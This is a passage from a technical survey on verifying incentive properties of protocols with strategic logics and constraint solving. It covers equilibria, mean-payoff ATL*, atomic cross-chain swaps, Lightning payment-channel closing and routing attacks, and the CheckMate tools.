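A game can have many equilibria with different payoffs, so defining "the" equilibrium value requires a rule for choosing among them. PRISM-games chooses an equilibrium with the largest total payoff, which gives a single number and suits a designer who can recommend strategies to the participants. The tool can also output the strategies.

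Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate the choice with an investment game. Three players have 10 euros each and can invest none, half or all of it. A factor *f* multiplies the total investment, and the players share the result equally. For *f* = 3, Kwiatkowska and colleagues list two equilibria, one in which nobody invests and the total profit is 0, and one in which everybody invests everything and the total profit is 60 euros.

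Every combination of investments is an equilibrium, because each euro a player invests returns exactly one euro to that player. The best total is still 60, so a formula that requires a total of at least 50 is true, but the players could settle on any smaller total, down to 0.

Secret sharing has the same problem. If all three parties are rational and none ever sends a share, no party can learn the secret by changing its strategy alone. Silence is therefore an equilibrium for every α and after any history. A positive answer from the tool guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but not that the parties will reach it or that each will receive a reasonable part of the total. The operator's "min" version is for payoffs that represent costs and does not find the worst equilibrium.

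A negative answer also needs careful interpretation, because the algorithm picks the best total again in every state and so leaves out equilibria in which the players respond to a deviation by switching to a worse equilibrium. The threat of that switch can sometimes support a higher total.

### Long-run averages

Expected totals suit protocols that end. If a protocol repeats forever, a total may grow without limit, and the average per step is a better measure. Najib (2026), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, adds such averages to ATL*. Each state has one or more numerical weights, and a formula has the form

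⟨⟨C⟩⟩_Λ ψ

where ψ is a temporal goal and Λ is a list of minimum averages, such as mp₁ ≥ 2. The formula is true if C has a single strategy that achieves ψ and all the averages in Λ, whatever the others do. If a run's averages never settle, the lowest level to which they keep returning counts.

In Najib's example, two robots must choose the same loading bay to move a pallet, and other traffic can block their aisle once before each delivery. A delivery adds 4 to the payoff of that bay's production line, and a blockage subtracts 1 from the payoff of each line. If the robots alternate between the bays and the traffic blocks them whenever it can, each line gains 4 − 2 = 2 every six steps, an average of 1/3 per step. The robots can therefore serve both lines forever and guarantee each line this average, and no strategy guarantees both lines more.

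The temporal goal and the averages must be checked together, because each may need a different strategy, as with the two rooms whose doors lock.

The algorithm turns each coalition operator into a two-player game in which C moves first and the others reply. It combines this game with an automaton for ψ, as in model checking for ATL*, and then solves a parity game with the averages as an extra condition. The automaton advances only once per round, because otherwise the extra state between move and reply would change the meaning of "next".

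| Temporal goals | Averages | C's memory | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| any | one weight | finite or unlimited | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| any | several weights | finite | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| any | several weights | unlimited | open |
| any | several weights | none | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL or GR(1), without nested coalition operators | one weight | finite or unlimited | in NP and coNP |

In the general case with one weight, the averages do not raise the complexity above that of ATL*, but they can require more memory. Suppose a player must keep returning to a state worth 0 but can otherwise stay in a state worth 1. To achieve an average of exactly 1, the player must make each stay longer than the last, which is impossible with finite memory. An average of 1 − 1/*b* needs at least *b*/2 memory states.

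For a repeated protocol, the weights can record what each participant gains or loses in each state. The logic can then express several incentive properties.

- ⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩_Λ GF *offer*, with Λ requiring Bob's average to be at least 0, means that he can keep making offers forever without a long-run loss.
- ⟨⟨Alice, Bob, Charlie⟩⟩_Λ G (*sent* → F *received*), with a minimum average for each, means that they can run a reliable exchange that is worthwhile for all three.
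- ⟨⟨Alice, Charlie⟩⟩_Λ *true*, in a model where Bob has only the protocol's moves, means that Alice and Charlie can reach the averages in Λ by deviating together. If these are higher than what they earn by following the protocol, the deviation pays.

The third property suits the three-way trade without a trusted third party, because stealing a single item does not raise a long-run average, while losing all future trade with Bob lowers it. The logic is unsuitable for a single exchange or for sharing one secret, because a one-time gain does not affect the average, however large it is.

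The analyst also has to supply the averages in Λ as fixed numbers. Najib points out that the logic has no way to express a comparison between the payoffs of two strategy profiles, so no formula can directly state "there is a profile from which no coalition can gain by deviating". Such a formula would need both the strategy variables of Strategy Logic and terms for payoffs. The method also assumes perfect information and deterministic moves, so it does not directly extend to protocols that rely on hidden or random bits, such as Halpern and Teague's.

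## Atomic swaps and payment channels

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and a smart contract is a program that runs on it. A smart contract can hold assets and release them under fixed rules, so it can replace the trusted third party in an exchange. If Alice's asset *a* and Bob's asset *b* are on the same blockchain, both can deposit them in one contract, which transfers them together. Van der Meyden (2018), in *On the specification and verification of atomic swap smart contracts*, points out that Alice and Bob must then trust the code instead of a person, and that badly written contracts have already caused large losses.

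### Two locks and two deadlines

If the assets are on different blockchains, no single contract can hold both. An atomic swap, in which either both transfers happen or neither does, then needs two contracts, each with a hash lock and a time lock. The hash lock uses a function *h* that is easy to compute but practically impossible to invert. A contract locked with *h*(*s*) releases its asset to the recipient only if they supply *s*. If they have not done so by a deadline, the time lock returns the asset to its owner.

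| Step | Who is exposed afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1. Alice picks a random secret *s* | nobody |
| 2. Alice locks *a* for Bob with *h*(*s*) and deadline *t*₂ | Alice, who may have to wait until *t*₂ to get *a* back |
| 3. Bob locks *b* for Alice with the same *h*(*s*) and an earlier deadline *t*₁ | Bob too, because Alice decides whether the swap goes ahead |
| 4. Alice claims *b*, which publishes *s* | Bob, who must claim *a* before *t*₂ |
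| 5. Bob uses *s* to claim *a* | nobody |

The gap between the deadlines protects Bob. If it is too short, Alice can claim *b* just before *t*₁, and Bob's claim to *a* may arrive after *t*₂, when Alice can take *a* back. As in the Zhou-Gollmann protocol, safety depends on a known maximum delay.

Even with a long enough gap, the state after step 3 is unbalanced for Bob in Kähler's sense, because Alice can still complete the swap or let it lapse. She can watch prices until *t*₁ and go ahead only if the swap has become a good deal.

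### From ATL to named strategies

Van der Meyden works out what a swap should guarantee using the contract on a single blockchain. Each party can deposit an asset or cancel to get it back, and once both deposits are in, either party can finalise the swap. Let *swapped* mean that Alice holds *b* and Bob holds *a*. The first requirement is effectiveness:

⟨⟨Alice, Bob⟩⟩F *swapped*

Alice should also be able to recover her asset if Bob does not cooperate. The obvious formula, ⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩F (*Alice holds a*), is too strong, because Bob may deposit and finalise before her cancellation reaches the blockchain. She then holds *b*, which is what she wanted in the first place. A weaker formula is enough:

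R_A = ⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩F (*Alice holds a* ∨ *Alice holds b*)

R_B is the same for Bob. One can try to combine the requirements in ATL*, writing φ W ψ for "φ holds until ψ does, or forever if ψ never does":

⟨⟨Alice, Bob⟩⟩(F *swapped* ∧ ((R_A ∧ R_B) W *swapped*))

This covers only runs in which both follow the joint strategy. If Bob misbehaves from the start and Alice deposits her asset anyway, the formula leaves open whether she can recover it. She needs a single strategy that completes the swap with a cooperative Bob and keeps her safe from any other Bob. Melissen's one-step games showed that ATL* cannot express this in general, and van der Meyden also turns to Strategy Logic. In the notation used earlier for Nash equilibrium, the requirement is

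∃α ∃β [ (α, β) F *swapped* ∧ ∀*y* (α, *y*)(R_A W *swapped*) ∧ ∀*x* (*x*, β)(R_B W *swapped*) ]

Here α and β are the cooperative strategies of Alice and Bob, *y* is anything Bob might do instead, and *x* is anything Alice might do.

Suppose Bob can store a hash value in the contract, and Alice can cancel only by supplying a string with that hash. R_A is still true if such a string exists, even though finding it could be computationally infeasible for her. Adding a knowledge operator would not help, because the usual logics of knowledge assume unlimited computing power. Van der Meyden therefore also names the recovery strategies and moves them to the front of the formula, alongside α and β.

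Requiring the designer to provide the recovery strategy as instructions that Alice can carry out excludes the bad contract. Reordering the formula alone does not, because "supply a string with whatever hash is stored" still counts as a strategy.

### Checking a swap with temporal logic

If the designer supplies the strategies, the checker doesn't have to search for them and only has to test temporal formulas on the runs in which Alice or Bob follows them. Van der Meyden did this with the model checker MCK. At every step, each player is in one of three modes, "cooperate", "recover" or "random", and the random mode allows any action in the model, including malicious ones. "Alice plays α" can then be written as an ordinary statement about her mode.

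MCK checked the single-blockchain contract in less than a second. It confirmed that the swap succeeds if both parties cooperate, and that a party who has cooperated so far can still recover one of the two assets. The stronger claims that Alice can always recover *a* and that Bob can always recover *b* turned out to be false.

The swap between two blockchains took about 17 seconds. Claiming a refund after the deadline is part of cooperating here, so each player needs only one strategy, and Alice's protection becomes

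⟨⟨∅⟩⟩(G *Alice cooperates* → GF (*Alice holds a* ∨ *Alice holds b*))

This formula and its counterpart for Bob are both true in the model, where Alice and Bob take turns and the deadlines are steps 6 and 8. If Alice claims *b* at step 6, Bob can claim *a* at step 7, one step before Alice could take *a* back.

In the model, each player either knows the secret or doesn't, and every action takes effect immediately. The result therefore confirms the order of the steps and deadlines, but it doesn't show how many hours apart the deadlines should be on a real network.

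Van der Meyden concludes that strategic logics are useful for working out the requirements, but that temporal logic is enough to verify these concrete implementations. Temporal logic is enough only when there are strategies to test. If the supplied strategies fail, others might succeed, and searching for them is a strategic problem.

### Swaps among many parties

Herlihy (2018), in *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps*, extends the idea to any number of parties, using a directed graph with an arrow for each transfer. The protocol has three guarantees:

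- If everybody follows the protocol, all transfers take place.
- If a coalition deviates, nobody who follows the protocol ends up worse off.
- No coalition has an incentive to deviate.

Van der Meyden's checks correspond to the first two guarantees, for two parties. The third guarantee concerns preferences, which the MCK models do not contain. *On HTLC-Based Protocols for Multi-Party Cross-Chain Swaps* (2024) calls this guarantee strong Nash equilibrium, meaning that no coalition can make all its members better off by deviating together. Herlihy's second guarantee covers harm to outsiders, which is the concern of strong secure equilibrium.

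Herlihy proves that such a protocol requires a strongly connected graph, in which every party can be reached from every other by following the arrows. Otherwise, some group would give assets to outsiders and get nothing back, so its members would do better to keep their assets. The parties who generate the secrets must also include at least one member of every cycle in the graph.

In Herlihy's protocol for general graphs, opening a lock requires a chain of signatures as well as the secret, so simple hash locks are not enough. *On HTLC-Based Protocols for Multi-Party Cross-Chain Swaps* proves that atomic protocols using only simple hashed timelock contracts exist exactly for a restricted class called reuniclus graphs. Van der Meyden expects that temporal logic could handle Herlihy's protocol if the model recorded who had signed what.

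### Closing a payment channel

A payment channel lets two parties pay each other many times while using the blockchain only to open and close the channel. Alice and Bob deposit coins in a shared account, and after each payment they sign a new statement of their balances. They can close the channel together, or either of them can close it alone by publishing the latest statement. Bitcoin's Lightning Network is the best-known network of such channels.

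Alice may be tempted to publish an outdated statement from a time when she had more money. Lightning therefore makes her wait for her coins if she closes the channel alone. While she waits, Bob can take everything in the channel by proving that the statement is outdated, but he has to pay a transaction fee *f*. *Towards a Game-Theoretic Security Analysis of Off-Chain Protocols* (Rain, Avarikioti and colleagues, 2021) examines when this punishment works.

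A small version of their game appears in *CheckMate* (Brugger, Kovács and colleagues, 2023). Alice moves first, and each party's payoff is its gain or loss relative to what it is owed.

| Alice's move | Bob's reply | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes to close together | signs | α | α |
| Proposes to close together | ignores it | −*a* | −*b* |
| Publishes the latest statement | none | α − ε | α |
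| Publishes an outdated statement | ignores it | *d* + α − ε | −*d* + α |
| Publishes an outdated statement | proves it | −*a* | *a* − *f* + α |

Here *a* and *b* are the current balances, and *d* is the extra amount that the outdated statement gives Alice. α is the benefit of having the channel closed, and ε is the cost of waiting. Both are infinitesimals (positive but smaller than any amount of money), and ε is smaller than α.

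### Three security properties

A protocol specifies an honest history, a path from the root of the game tree to a leaf. Rain and colleagues call this history secure if, for each property below, some strategy profile σ leads to the history and has that property. Here *u*ₚ is player *p*'s payoff.

- Weak immunity: a player who follows σ never ends up with a negative payoff, whatever the others do. For every player *p* and all strategies τ of the others, *u*ₚ(σₚ, τ) ≥ 0.
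- Collusion resilience: no group *S* that leaves out at least one player can raise its total payoff by deviating. For all strategies τ of *S*, the sum of *u*ₚ(σ) over *S* is at least the sum of *u*ₚ when *S* plays τ and everyone else follows σ.
- Practicality: σ is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so it does not rely on empty threats.

Brugger and colleagues add weaker immunity, which tolerates infinitesimal losses such as having to wait.

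The three properties may rely on different strategies. *Divide and Conquer* (Bocevska, Petković Komel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a newcomer can enter a market or stay out. In the honest history, it stays out. If it enters, the established company can share the profits or start a price war that hurts both. The history is weak immune because the company can avoid a loss by sharing, and collusion resilient because a price war would make entry unprofitable. The company cannot do both. Once the newcomer has entered, the company does better by sharing, so the newcomer should enter and the honest history is not practical.

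### When punishment is worth the fee

In the channel, Bob gains *a* − *f* by proving that Alice's statement is outdated and loses *d* by ignoring it. He is therefore willing to provide the proof if *a* + *d* ≥ *f*, where *a* + *d* is Alice's balance in the outdated statement. He avoids any loss only under the stronger condition *a* ≥ *f*.

In an example by Rain and colleagues, the fee is 2 and the balances, with Alice's listed first, start at (5, 5) and then change to (3, 7), (1.8, 8.2) and (1, 9). The table leaves out the infinitesimals and assumes that Alice publishes the previous statement.

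| Current balances | Outdated statement | Bob ignores it | Bob proves it | Better for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7 | 5, 5 | −2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | proving |
| 1.8, 8.2 | 3, 7 | −1.2 | 1.8 − 2 = −0.2 | proving |
| 1, 9 | 1.8, 8.2 | −0.8 | 1 − 2 = −1 | ignoring |

At (3, 7), Alice would lose her 3 coins by cheating. At (1.8, 8.2), she would still lose everything, but a malicious Alice could cost Bob 0.2, so honest closing is not weak immune. At (1, 9), Bob does better by letting her cheat, and she gains 0.8, so practicality fails too. Collusion resilience still holds because Bob could threaten to prove the cheating, but the threat is not credible because he would lose by carrying it out.

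Rain and colleagues advise never letting the other party's balance fall below *f*. They prove that if both balances are at least *f* and the parties cannot agree on new balances during closing, then closing together and closing alone are both secure.

Whether closing alone is practical depends on what the model includes. In the small tree, it is not, because Bob would sign a proposal to close together, which saves Alice the wait. In the fuller game, Alice can still close alone if Bob ignores her proposal. He gets α either way and may well ignore it, so closing alone is practical. If the parties can also change the balances during closing, closing alone is no longer practical.

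### Payments through intermediaries

Lightning also lets people pay each other without sharing a channel. Suppose Alice pays Bob 100 through Charlie, Dave and Erin, who each charge a fee of 1. Bob picks a secret and sends Alice its hash. Alice locks 103 for Charlie, Charlie locks 102 for Dave, Dave locks 101 for Erin, and Erin locks 100 for Bob, all using this hash. Bob reveals the secret to collect his 100, and Erin, Dave and Charlie can then use it in turn to collect what they are owed.

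In the Wormhole attack, Erin gives the secret directly to Charlie, who collects 103 from Alice. Dave never learns the secret, so the locks on either side of him expire. Erin has paid out 100, so she and Charlie together earn 3 instead of 2, while Dave earns nothing for tying up his money.

Rain and colleagues prove that the attack violates collusion resilience. Neither strong Nash equilibrium nor strong secure equilibrium would rule it out with these payoffs, because Erin loses 100 unless Charlie compensates her. Collusion resilience adds up the group's payoffs because the members may share the proceeds or all be the same person.

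Routing is also vulnerable to griefing, in which someone stops cooperating and leaves other people's money locked until the deadlines pass. This violates weak immunity, because the victims have to wait. A variant called Fulgor gives each lock a different secret, which prevents the Wormhole attack but not griefing.

### CheckMate

The full closing game has about 16 trillion strategy profiles, so Brugger and colleagues built a tool, CheckMate, to analyse such games automatically. It assigns a yes-or-no variable to each action at each point in the tree and requires that

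- the players choose exactly one action at each point,
- these actions produce the honest history,
- the security property holds for all amounts that satisfy the stated assumptions.

A constraint solver then determines whether some choice of actions meets all three conditions. If the right choice depends on an unknown comparison, such as whether *a* ≥ *f*, CheckMate splits the problem into two cases. If a property fails, the tool can describe an attack and compute the weakest extra condition that would make the property true. *Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security* (Rain, Brugger and colleagues, 2024) tests a faster version on 15 games. Five of the games model blockchain protocols, and the largest of those five has 36,113 nodes.

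CheckMate2.0, which Bocevska and colleagues introduced in 2025, works up from the leaves of the tree instead of giving the solver the whole tree. It uses four rules to check weak immunity for Alice.

1. A leaf passes if her payoff is at least 0.
2. A point where somebody else moves passes if all its branches pass.
3. A point on the honest path where she moves passes if the honest branch passes.
4. Any other point where she moves passes if at least one branch passes.

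The solver now only has to compare payoffs. The next table gives running times in seconds. In the closing game, the honest history is the one in which the players close the channel together.

| Game | Nodes | Property | Holds? | 2024 version | CheckMate2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing, 2 players | 221 | weak immunity | yes | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| | | collusion resilience | yes | 0.023 | 0.013 |
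| | | practicality | yes | 0.345 | 2.144 |
| Routing, 3 players | 21,688 | weak immunity | no | 0.984 | 0.248 |
| | | weaker immunity | yes | 1.008 | 0.514 |
| | | collusion resilience | no | 1.886 | 0.272 |
| | | practicality | no | 34.7 | 33.2 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 549,946 | weak immunity | yes | 255 | 5.3 |
| | | practicality | yes | over 8 hours | 36.5 |

The new version is slower at checking practicality in the closing game, where it called the solver 38,220 times instead of once. Its main advantage is that it can discard a part of the tree after analysing it. The four-player routing game has a tree of 144,342,306 nodes, too large for the 200 GB of disk space available. Bocevska and colleagues generated and analysed 1,440 subtrees one at a time and kept only the results, which left a tree of 1,836 nodes. Like the three-player version, the four-player game satisfies weaker immunity but none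 of the other three properties.

For collusion resilience, CheckMate2.0 checks each group of deviators separately. Bocevska and colleagues state that this is equivalent to the original definition, but with three or more players it can accept games that the original definition rejects. Suppose honest play gives Alice, Bob and Charlie 1, 5 and 1. If Alice deviates, Bob can choose between the payoffs (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3). To stop Alice alone, he must choose (0, 0, 3). To stop Alice and Charlie together, he must choose (2, 0, 0), because (0, 0, 3) gives them a total of 3, more than the 2 they get from honest play. Bob can stop either group if he knows which one he faces, but the original definition requires one strategy that stops both. The positive result for the closing game still holds because that game has only two players, and a negative result is always correct.

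### Strategic logic and constraint solving

CheckMate2.0's rules for weak immunity follow the same pattern as ATL model checking. If the amounts are fixed numbers, ATL can therefore express weak immunity for Alice:

⟨⟨honest Alice⟩⟩F (*end* ∧ *Alice's payoff is at least 0*)

"Honest" means that she must take the honest action on the honest path but may choose freely elsewhere. Resilience against a particular group *S* is similar:

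⟨⟨honest players outside S⟩⟩F (*end* ∧ *the total for S is at most its honest total*)

Requiring one strategy against all groups takes Strategy Logic, and so does practicality.

| Step | Logic on a state graph | Constraint solving on a game tree |
|---|---|---|
| Build the model | States may repeat, so runs can be endless | Every run ends at a leaf |
| Enter the amounts | Fixed numbers | Unknowns, with assumptions about them |
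| State the requirement | Any formula of the logic | Fixed security properties of an honest history |
| Compute the answer | Add or remove states until nothing changes | Combine results from the leaves upwards and split cases |
| Explain a failure | Often no error trace for strategic formulas | An attack and the missing condition |

How a tool treats amounts matters most for payment channels. With *f* = 2, a model checker could find that the channel is safe at *a* = 3 and unsafe at *a* = 1, but a person would have to infer the general condition *a* ≥ *f* from such cases. CheckMate can derive the condition automatically.

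Some of van der Meyden's requirements also carry over to CheckMate. The swap between two blockchains has deadlines, so one can model it as a finite tree with the completed swap as the honest history. If Alice's payoff is −1 when she ends up with neither asset and 0 otherwise, weak immunity means that she ends up with at least one asset if she follows the protocol. Requirements about endless behaviour, such as that managers keep exchanging news forever, cannot be expressed in a finite tree.

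CheckMate's properties also do not include balance, so the tool would not report that Alice can decide the outcome of the swap after step 3. Her choice is valuable mainly because prices may change while Bob waits. Bocevska and colleagues leave external events such as price changes to future work.
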